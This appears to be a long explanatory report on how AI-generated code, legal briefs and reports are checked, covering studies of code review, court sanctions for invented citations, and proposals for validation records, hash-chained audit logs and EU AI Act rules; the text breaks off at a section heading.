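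*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI may not account for all of that increase, as the paper's main estimate is that adopting and continuing to use AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

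The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The last two columns of the table are rough counts calculated from the published shares and the growth in volume.

| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | Per 100 pull requests before | Per 310 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
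| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed and commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no one other than the author reviewed rose about ninefold. The median size of a change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without commenting. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves without looking, so the decline in comments suggests less careful review but doesn't prove it.

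The falling share of human review has several possible causes, which the records can't separate. People may have relaxed because an AI reviewer had already looked at the code. Reviewers may also have run out of time, since the workload doubled over the same period. The company also began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so in those cases the company itself decided to skip human review.

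Reviewers didn't appear to be more lenient towards AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was set, those labelled AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

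### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as AI use grew. If thinner review had let many more errors through, developers might have had to undo more changes. He and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right for serious errors that developers notice quickly and fix by reverting the change.

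A flat revert rate is weak evidence that review still catches as many errors as before. Suppose 40 of 1,000 merged changes contain an error and developers revert 10 of those 40. If less thorough review then lets through 80 faulty changes per 1,000 and developers still revert only 10, the revert rate stays the same. Developers might revert a smaller share because the new errors are subtler, or because AI has made it quicker to write a fix than to undo the change and start again.

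Some evidence suggests that developers using AI fix more bugs. For a developer using AI at the April 2026 level, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old bugs or with new errors in AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, but this test covers only fixes by the same person in the same repository.

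Growth in volume can also make the revert rate look lower than it is. The company's pull requests grew by about 9% a month on average. If developers revert a change a month after merging it, researchers divide reverts of last month's code by this month's larger total, which lowers the rate by about 8%. That could hide a small rise in reverts, but not a doubling.

In the study, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which undo an earlier change. This means that developers seldom labelled reverts as AI-written. The figure doesn't measure how often they undid AI-written changes.

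The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more poor changes, or developers may have abandoned more drafts because AI made them easy to produce. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality because the standard for approval may have changed.

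The flat revert rate is equally compatible with review being as good as before. AI reviewers may catch the errors that people used to find, or the earlier human reviews may have caught few errors. The company could distinguish these possibilities by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers find. Without such a test, the data rule out an obvious disaster but not a slow build-up of unnoticed errors.

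### Review in other repositories

The company in He and colleagues' study had adopted AI with unusual enthusiasm and did not limit spending on the tools, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and counts a pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs.

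The gap in review between AI users' code and other code disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of the gap, and that the typical AI user's code got as much review as anyone else's. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%. When the researchers followed the same active repositories over time, the rate fell only to about 40%, so roughly half of the decline may come from changes in which repositories were active.

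Studies of other repositories differ on how closely people examine AI-assisted code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members. The reverse was true for pull requests written without AI. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by people, even though all five agents' pull requests were merged faster.

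The studies may disagree largely because they cover different projects and define AI use differently. Comment counts can also be misleading if they include comments by bots. At He and colleagues' company, review bots wrote about half of all comments, so the researchers had to exclude them to measure human attention.

These records cannot confirm or refute Sonar's finding that 48% of developers always check AI code before committing it, because Sonar asked about developers' own checks and the repositories record what colleagues did afterwards. A developer might test a change thoroughly and then merge it without review, or submit it unread and leave the checking to a colleague. To compare what people say with what they do, researchers would have to survey and observe the same people.

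### Products that use one model to review another's work

The AI reviewers in these repositories may use the same model as the generator or a different one. Some products are built for cross-model review. For example, OpenAI's Codex plugin for Claude Code lets developers have Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review code they wrote with Anthropic's Claude.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews, found that AI review of some kind had become routine among the developers it covered, with only 1% having no experience of it. Between 39% and 46%, depending on the use, had AI draft review comments under their supervision, and 13% to 23% let AI write them autonomously. 14% of respondents had AI agents assign other agents to review pull requests, sometimes several to the same one.

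When reviewing a pull request that already had AI comments, 89% of these developers said they checked whether the comments were valid. One interviewee did this by opening the lines of code a comment was attached to. The 89% figure doesn't show how often or how well they check, so it isn't comparable with Sonar's figure for developers who always check. The study also found no support for the idea that AI review removes the burden of handling more pull requests.

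The acceptance rate, the share of the reviewer's comments that developers act on, is the easiest measure of success for the maker of a review product to collect. It differs from precision, the share of comments that are valid. Suppose a product makes 100 comments, 60 of them valid, and developers act on 50 of the valid ones and 20 of the others. The acceptance rate is 70% but precision is 60%, and acting on the 20 invalid comments may have introduced new errors. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure recall, the share of errors that the product finds. If the code had 200 errors and each valid comment identified a different one, the product missed 140 of them.

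Companies' figures on their AI use provide even less information about errors. Libnanews reports that Uber attributes more than 70% of its change requests to AI agents and also uses agents for code review, but notes that these are Uber's own results, not an independent evaluation. The 70% figure measures how much work Uber gives to agents, not how many errors its reviewing agents find.

Benchmark results can't show how well review products perform at work either. When Xiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite programs by Claude Opus 4.7, it broke more of them than it fixed. A review product that only comments might do better, because developers can reject bad comments, or worse, because code at work is part of a larger system that the reviewer may not fully understand.

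No published independent field trial appears to have randomly assigned cross-model review to ordinary work and counted the errors that got through. He and colleagues say the evaluation of automated reviewers is only beginning. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), one of the independent studies, examines review agents in GitHub pull requests. Such studies use real code, but teams choose which changes to leave to an agent. A change that only an agent reviewed may remain unmerged because nobody on the project wanted it, however good the review was.

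## Court filings and publications that went out unchecked

A code repository records that someone approved a change, but seldom what that person did before approving it. Court orders can reveal more, because a judge who finds a false citation can make the lawyer explain, sometimes under oath, how it got into the brief.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a brief in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Judge Katherine Polk Failla explains in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that lawyers must, at a minimum, read the cases they cite.

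### No check by the author

In the simplest cases, a lawyer copies a chatbot's output without checking it. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. According to *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin, 2026), two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

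Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of such cases. The Straits Times reported in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that he had found 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and about 1,600, from 35 countries, by June. In the latest count, the software vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases in the 10 October version of the database, 1,492 of them in the United States.

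Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Many of those people were not lawyers. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, used the database to report 239 US cases involving lawyers as of February 2026, excluding judges and people who represented themselves.

The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many of those were checked. The 2,184 recorded cases would represent about 1% of AI-assisted filings if there were 200,000 such filings, or about 0.01% if there were 20 million.

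The trend is also hard to interpret. The Straits Times reports that hallucinations in court filings rose eightfold in a year, based on Charlotin's data. Lawyers may have used AI more or checked its output less, but judges and opponents may also have looked harder for errors. The database relies partly on tips from the public, so it probably receives more tips as it becomes better known.

In 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), lawyers blame IT problems, family emergencies, illness and their assistants. People facing a penalty have a motive to give sympathetic reasons, so these explanations are weak evidence of why lawyers skip checks.

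The output of specialised legal tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but those rates are far above the 4.3% at which checking broke even for the analyst.

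### AI used as the check

In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer Steven Feldman said that he had put his brief through AI review three times, but 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He also attributed quotations to real cases that didn't contain them. Feldman filed the brief on 20 June 2025, asking the court to dismiss a trademark infringement suit that the toy company Flycatcher had brought against his client, Affable Avenue, and other businesses.

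Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, noticed the false citations within two days. He sent Feldman a list of them and urged him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up a research subscription, and he asked MacMull to check his corrected draft. MacMull refused and informed the court.

Feldman then made the same kind of mistake twice more. When Failla ordered him to explain himself, he quoted a law firm's article about *Mata v. Avianca* but attributed the words to the case itself. In August, two weeks before a hearing on his conduct, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. The correct citation was in several earlier documents, including one of his own letters.

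At the hearing, Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and run some of his arguments through vLex, a legal research tool with AI features. He said he then used Paxton AI to check the citations and ran the brief through AI again. He thought the AI checks had introduced the false citations, which he had mistaken for corrections. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. A bar association library offered access to the main legal databases, but he said he had not had time to go there.

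Failla found this account incoherent and inconsistent, and did not believe it. She concluded that AI had invented the citations and that Feldman had never properly verified them. The case therefore doesn't establish that three AI reviews took place, or what the reviewing tools received if they did.

The number of errors is also hard to reconcile with three effective reviews. If three independent reviewers each caught half of the false citations, all three would miss one in eight. For 14 to remain, the brief would have had to start with about 112 false citations, nearly twice the number of cases it cited. If Feldman did run the three reviews, the reviewers may have missed the same errors, never looked the cases up, or added errors of their own.

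Feldman had broken the rules whether or not his account was true. Failla pointed out that even if she believed every word of it, he would still have filed citations to cases he hadn't read.

On 5 February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. She stressed that she did not object to lawyers using AI. Her reasons were that Feldman had repeatedly refused to verify his filings, had continued after explicit warnings, and had not been candid about what he had done. The outcome is therefore a poor guide to what a lawyer can expect after a single unchecked brief.

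In October, Failla also ordered Feldman to pay for MacMull's work. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), MacMull asked for $43,086.59. Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman worked alone and had limited means, and awarded $38,877.59. At $575 an hour, the fees MacMull requested imply about 73 hours of work, including the time he spent preparing the claim. Looking up 60 cases before filing would presumably have taken far less time. As in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model of delegation, much of the loss fell on someone other than the person who skipped the check, in this case Feldman's client.

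*Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes Judge Jerry Edwards's order in a Louisiana injury case. The plaintiff's lawyer had Claude write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors, but it produced more false material, and he filed the new version without reading it. Edwards fined him $1,000 and, according to The Straits Times, ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work.

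The clerk's check covered only the first draft. A corrected draft can contain new errors, so someone has to check at least the parts that changed. Telling a model that a quotation is false also doesn't give it the correct wording, which it can get reliably only from the court's opinion.

The lawyer told the court that in future "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation before filing. That would close this gap if the check came after the last edit.

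We can't tell from either case whether AI checks fail more often than human ones. Suppose lawyers personally check 10,000 briefs and miss false citations in 2% of them, while AI tools check 1,000 and miss them in 10%. A complete list of failures would contain 200 briefs checked by lawyers and 100 checked by AI, so human checking would look worse even though its failure rate was one-fifth as high.

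### Human reviewers who did not review

Five lawyers signed briefs containing invented citations in a Kansas patent case, and none of them noticed. One of them, Sandeep Seth, described how it happened in a sworn declaration in Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026). Lexos was suing the retailer Overstock, which wanted to exclude Lexos's technical expert because he had used an incomplete definition of a patent term.

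Seth wrote most of the argument himself and then turned to ChatGPT for supporting cases. He first asked it to argue that the expert's report should stay in. For the next draft, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour, because he thought this would produce the best cases. Both times he asked only for support for his position, but he would have had to look up the citations to find the false ones.

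He copied the results into drafts and sent the drafts to his colleagues without saying he had used AI. He had intended to check the citations before filing. His mother and aunt were dying at the time, and he wrote that he didn't check the citations either because he thought he already had or because of his "scrambled state of mind". A list of the citations he had checked would have ruled out the first explanation.

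Judge Julie Robinson held that all five signers had violated Rule 11, as Thyagarajan reported for the legal news site Bar and Bench. She fined four of them a total of $12,000, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* (2026). The fifth, Michael Doell, avoided sanctions, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

Straight Arrow News reported that the other three lawyers who were fined had signed without checking. They may have seen little reason to check, since Seth said he had practised for over thirty years without a sanction and had never before used AI to add citations. Under the break-even rule, a check looks like a waste of time when the expected error rate is low. But if every signer reasons that way, a filing can carry five signatures without anyone having checked it.

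Other courts have faced the same problem. In *Gentry v. Thompson* (2026), Judge Carl Barbier ordered four defence lawyers to explain a brief with nine nonexistent citations. In a Mississippi case, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers from both sides a total of $8,000. The Straits Times quotes her warning about local counsel (lawyers based near the court who help an outside legal team) acting as a "rubberstamp". Illinois Courts reports that two federal judges also withdrew rulings after acknowledging that their staff had used AI tools that invented citations.

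An opposing lawyer has more reason than a colleague to look for errors, but may still miss them. In March 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided an immigration appeal whose opening brief contained two nonexistent cases and an invented quotation, according to FindLaw's text of *Danuta Dec v. Markwayne Mullin* (2026). The government's lawyers did not report them, which the court said gave it "pause". The court publicly admonished Dec's lawyer but imposed no other penalty. The National Law Review notes that the court did not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief.

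The false citations were in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely the appeals court examines the decision under appeal. The two sides agreed on that standard, so the government had little to gain from checking those citations. MacMull, by contrast, found Feldman's errors in a brief from a party on his own side of the case. Whether an outsider checks a citation may therefore depend on who happens to read the brief closely and whether the passage matters to the dispute.

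*Dec* is weaker evidence about AI. Dec's lawyer denied using it and said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The court noted that the errors looked like AI hallucinations, but considered her denial plausible. If her explanation is right, an earlier brief may contain the same false citations, still unreported.

### Reports, journalism and books

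Outside the courts, it is often less clear which check failed, because no judge can make an author explain what went wrong. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report, produced under a contract worth about A$440,000, examined the system Australia uses to enforce job-search rules for people on benefits.

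Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the government had published the report. One reference credited another academic with a book Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model to prepare it. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

Both Deloitte and the department had the report before the public did, and either could have looked up the references. The errors may have done harm even though the recommendations didn't change, because a reader who finds that some cited evidence doesn't exist has good reason to doubt the rest until someone checks it.

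In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a software developer. The developer pointed out that he had never said them. The reporter said he had not compared the quotations with the developer's original blog post, which would have taken only minutes.

Book publishers have had similar failures. In 2025 the website Retraction Watch checked 18 of the 46 citations in a machine-learning textbook from the academic publisher Springer Nature, and found that two thirds of those 18 either didn't exist or had substantial errors. As with the Deloitte report, someone outside the publication process found the errors, and only after the book was on sale.

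### Errors that nobody finds

Invented citations and quotations are unusually easy to detect. A reader can search for a case or a book and find that it doesn't exist, and people can tell when a quotation attributed to them is invented. In court, opponents and judges may also look up a filing's citations. Readers of the analyst's €42 million revenue figure have no similar clue that it might be wrong.

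The Louisiana brief contained subtler errors, which can escape notice. Judge Edwards explained in his earlier order in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (2026) that he was deciding an ordinary motion when he came to a statement of law with two citations. Both cases existed, but neither concerned the point the brief cited them for. This made him suspicious of the other citations, so he compared the quotations with the original opinions.

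Several quotations did not appear in the opinions. Two others differed from the real text by one word each, with "policy" in place of "purpose" and "tortfeasor" in place of "defendant". Edwards might never have found these small changes without the first two bad citations. A tool that only confirmed that each case existed would have passed all of these quotations.

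## What a record of a check should contain

If a lawyer writes "citations checked" on a draft, a reader can't tell whether the lawyer searched for each case by name or compared every quotation with the court's opinion. Only the comparison would have caught the altered words in the Louisiana brief.

A validation record has to state what the checker examined, what they compared it with and what they found, not only that a check took place, so that another person can repeat the check.

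The record should include the reviewing model's full response, because a model's review, unlike a lookup, can't be repeated exactly. The findings can vary widely from run to run, as they did in Song's experiment, and a company may withdraw a model before anyone tries to run it again.

### The fields

The record should identify the exact version of the output that was checked. In the Colorado defamation case *Coomer v. Lindell*, two lawyers said they had checked their citations but filed an earlier draft by mistake, according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Attorneys For Submitting Brief With AI-Generated False Citations*. The judge found much the same errors in the draft they said they had meant to file. A record that identified the version would have shown which draft, if any, they had checked.

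The record should give the model version for both the generator and the reviewer, because a company can change the model behind a product name such as "ChatGPT". It should also include any setting that affects the result, such as extended reasoning, along with the prompts as sent and the material each model received. Without the prompts and material, a reader can't tell whether the reviewer had the sources or had already seen an answer that might anchor it.

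For each piece of evidence, the record should give the source, the page and the date of retrieval. The date matters because the right answer can change. If a search finds nothing, the record should name the databases searched and the terms used, since the work may exist somewhere else.

The record should contain a finding for each claim, including the claims that turned out to be right. For a legal citation, the checker should record separately whether the case exists, whether the quotation is accurate and whether the case supports the point. The National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* describes a Colorado ruling from September 2026 in which a litigant had cited a real case for the opposite of what the court in that case had decided. A search would have found the case but missed the error. The checker should also be able to record "could not determine" as a finding.

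The record should then show what someone did about each finding and why. If they changed the text, the record should identify the new version and who checked the change.

The record should also include failed and incomplete reviews. An office that treats a timeout as a pass, much as Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as acceptances, will believe that unchecked work was checked.

The record should name both the person who did the check and the person responsible for it, since they may be different people. One of the *Coomer* lawyers said he had delegated citation checking to his co-counsel, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026). The record should also give start and end times for each review, so that a reader can see whether the review came before the last edit.

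### A complete record

The case, people and hashes in this example are invented. A law firm represents a shipper whose goods arrived late. A model drafted a sentence with a citation, a second model passed it, and a lawyer then looked up the citation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output checked | Draft 3 of the brief (PDF), paragraph 12; file hash begins 9f3a61c8 |
| Exact text | "A carrier that delivers late owes the shipper its lost profits, whether or not it knew of them. *Harlow v. Tessen Freight* (D. Kan. 2021)." |
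| Generator | Model A, version of 14 August 2026, extended reasoning off; wrote the text on 2 November 2026 at 14:02 |
| Generator's instructions and material | Prompt 31, stored in full, asking for cases that make late carriers pay lost profits; no access to case law |
| Model review, attempt 1 | Model B, version of 3 September 2026, extended reasoning off; began 14:10, connection failed 14:11; no result |
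| Model review, attempt 2 | Same model and settings, 14:12 to 14:13; completed; full response stored: "No errors found" |
| Model B's instructions and material | Prompt 32, stored in full, asking for any errors; saw paragraph 12 only, in a new conversation; no access to case law |
| Human review | Maria Lopez, associate, 15:05 to 15:20; had seen Model B's response |
| Evidence consulted | The court's opinion, downloaded from its website at 15:06 and stored; file hash begins 4be07d52; read pages 1 and 6 to 9 |
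| Does the case exist? | Yes; names, court and year match |
| Is the quotation accurate? | The sentence contains no quotation |
| Does the case support the point? | No; on page 8 the court refuses lost profits because the shipper had not told the carrier about them |
| Action | Daniel Osei, partner, dropped the argument; Lopez deleted the sentence at 15:25, creating draft 4 (PDF); file hash begins c25e8f04 |
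| Check of the change | Lopez compared drafts 3 and 4 from 15:28 to 15:32; nothing else had changed |
| Not checked | Whether later courts rejected the decision, since the brief no longer cites it |
| Person responsible | Osei, who read this record at 16:20 and signed the brief |
| Version filed | Draft 4, uploaded at 17:05; hash of the uploaded file matches |

A colleague who doubts Lopez's finding can check it within minutes by opening the stored opinion at page 8. The record also shows that Model B had no access to case law, so its approval was weak evidence.

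### Detecting later changes

The hashes in the record are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter gives an entirely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the uploaded brief has the same hash as draft 4, the files are identical. But saving a document in another format changes the hash even if the words stay the same, so the firm should hash the exact file it will submit.

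Someone who alters a record could also replace its hash. A chained log makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation for each new one:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

Here H is the hashing method. Suppose someone edits entry 2 of a log to hide a failed review. The hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 3, so a program that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

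Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose logs of this kind and provide a small program that keeps them. Their verifier recalculates each hash in turn and reports the first mismatch. They say this would reveal whether anyone had altered or truncated the log, but a plain chain can't guarantee that. Anyone who controls the file can edit entry 2 and recalculate the hashes of entries 2 to 5 in a fraction of a second. They can also delete entry 5, because the first four entries still form a valid chain.

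Ojewale and colleagues also describe stronger protections. The firm could send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every evening. If someone later rebuilt or shortened the chain, it would no longer contain the hash that the service holds. Entries added since the firm last sent a hash would still be unprotected.

A digital signature prevents anyone without Lopez's secret key from changing her entry and passing it off as hers. She signs the entry with that key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that it carries her signature and hasn't changed since. Lopez herself could still write a different entry and sign it, which is another reason to keep a hash outside the firm.

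These methods protect an entry only after someone has made it. If Lopez wrote that she had read pages 6 to 9 but never opened the opinion, the log would preserve her false statement unchanged. The stored opinion proves only that she had the file, and an outside timestamp proves only that the entry existed by a certain time. Neither proves that she read the pages, or that she did so when she said she did.

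A chain can't reveal an entry that nobody made. Someone could run ten reviews and log only the one that passed. Software that writes an entry at the start of every review would expose the other nine, unless the person ran them on another system.

### From models to individual outputs

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a model from its training data to its use. Software logs technical events, such as a new version going live, while people log approvals, exceptions to the usual controls and formal statements. The record of each human decision includes its owner, reason and scope, with links to supporting documents.

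In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would show investigators which version the customer had used, which instructions the bank had given it and who had approved its release, but not necessarily whether anyone had checked that recommendation. The standard fields identify the model, dataset and deployment, so a validation record would also need the output, the evidence and the findings.

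The program shows that developers can build such a log with little extra code. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether having one changes how people behave.

### Cost, privacy and confidentiality

Software can record versions, prompts, times and hashes at almost no cost, but a person has to record the evidence and findings. If that work adds €3 to the analyst's €15 check, her break-even error rate rises from 4.3% to 5.1%. If it takes two minutes per citation, it adds two hours to the check of a brief with 60 citations. A firm might reasonably accept one line for each correct citation and require more detail only where the checker finds a problem.

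The calculation leaves out the work the record saves later. A colleague who can see that someone checked a figure against page 8 doesn't have to repeat the check, and a lawyer can answer a judge's questions from the file.

A complete record may contain a patient's details, a client's secrets or a lawyer's plans for a case. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping the full text in a separate store that fewer people can open. They also recommend logging who looks at the records, and warn against using them to surveil workers.

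A hash doesn't always hide what it represents. Someone who knows that an entry is the hash of a revenue figure in whole millions of euros can hash all 10,000 possible amounts up to €10 billion and look for a match. Adding a long secret value before hashing prevents this. However, if the firm deletes the original text and keeps only its hash, nobody can repeat the check.

Sending material to a second model also creates a confidentiality risk, because the company that runs the model may keep the material. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in California requires lawyers who use AI to comply with any order protecting confidential material and to keep records "sufficient to establish and corroborate" that they did (quoted in EDRM, 2026).

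Lawyers may worry that records of their prompts will reveal their strategy. US courts generally protect such preparatory material as "work product", but the Tenth Circuit's opinion in *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025) recounts that the court ordered a litigant to identify the AI tools, prompts and outputs behind her brief. Another litigant argued that a Colorado judge's order on AI use encroached on work product. The judge rejected that argument in April 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026). The order requires only a signed statement about AI use, so the ruling doesn't settle whether an opponent can demand the prompts.

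### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and those in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU has postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

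The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and let people monitor how it works in use. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to log for these purposes. A system could therefore record its inputs, outputs and faults without recording whether anyone checked an output.

Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems or have them developed, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret an output, disregard it or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't require a record of how they judged any particular output.

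The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Under Article 14, the organisation using the system can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate.

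Article 12 requires the logs for these biometric systems to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Some compliance guides, including Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)*, wrongly present the names of human reviewers as mandatory for every high-risk system.

Even the biometric list doesn't require enough detail for someone to repeat the check. The log doesn't have to include what the two people compared, whether they worked separately or whether either of them had doubts.

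Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. It also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Six months can be too short for a dispute. In *Flycatcher*, which the Act doesn't govern, the judge entered the default judgment more than seven months after Feldman filed his brief.

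### Court certification rules

US courts disagree about how much lawyers must disclose about using AI and checking its output. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, will certify that a human independently verified it. According to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), that person must have verified that the cited authorities exist and support the points they are cited for, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the filing follows the relevant rules. The court first proposed the requirement only for documents prepared with generative AI, then extended it to all filings.

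The rule covers the right questions, but the only evidence it requires is the lawyer's signature. The lawyer does not have to record who read which case. New York's statewide rule, in force since 1 June 2026, likewise requires an independent check for fabricated material but no disclosure of AI use. In courts that adopt its model rule, signing a filing certifies that it contains no fabricated material, according to Mondaq's *New York's Part 161*.

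Other judges ask for a separate statement. The Western District of Oklahoma's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, which apply to Chief Judge Scott Palk's cases, make the filer name the AI tool and certify that they checked the text it drafted. The District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign, but they may certify that "the filer or another human" reviewed the AI's text, so the certification need not identify the reviewer. A Texas judge, quoted in Yeary's (2026) survey of such orders, also specifies the evidence: a person must check AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases, so a second model's approval wouldn't be enough.

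A few judges ask for an account of the check. Judge John Cronan's rules, in the Southern District of New York's *Individual Civil Rules* (2025), require a certification "describing in detail the steps taken" to verify the authorities and facts that the AI tool generated. On a form for another judge in the same court, the signer states whether they reviewed the filing personally or supervised someone who did, and describes the steps taken. Such an account comes closest to a validation record, although a lawyer could describe a general routine without giving a finding for each citation.

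Rules that require lawyers to keep records tend to focus on what they typed into the AI. The Northern District of California's *Oneto v. Watson* (2025) quotes a standing order by Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín that required lawyers to keep all their prompts in case they became relevant. She revised the order the following month. Judge Kang's order also requires lawyers to keep track of which parts of a filing AI drafted. In the *Harlow* example, such records would show what the firm asked for and that Model A wrote the sentence, but not that Lopez opened the opinion at page 8.

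## How recorded checks can be audited

An auditor has to find out whether the recorded checks took place and whether they caught errors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, faces a similar problem with managers who review their company's accounts. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), confirming that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review works.

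### Signatures without independent checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, so a count of signatures would have shown almost full compliance. But only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's words or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

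*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how such checks arise on children's wards, where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. The researchers call the nurses' checks "performative at best". The nurses were short of time, and some saw no point in a second check when a familiar patient's dose hadn't changed. They may often have been right, but their signatures still implied an independent check that nobody had made.

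Signers can also misunderstand what they are confirming. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* covers 16 hospital trusts in England. Under one trust's policy, the second signature was supposed to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses there thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe, so they could sign honestly without looking at the pump.

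### Redoing a recorded check

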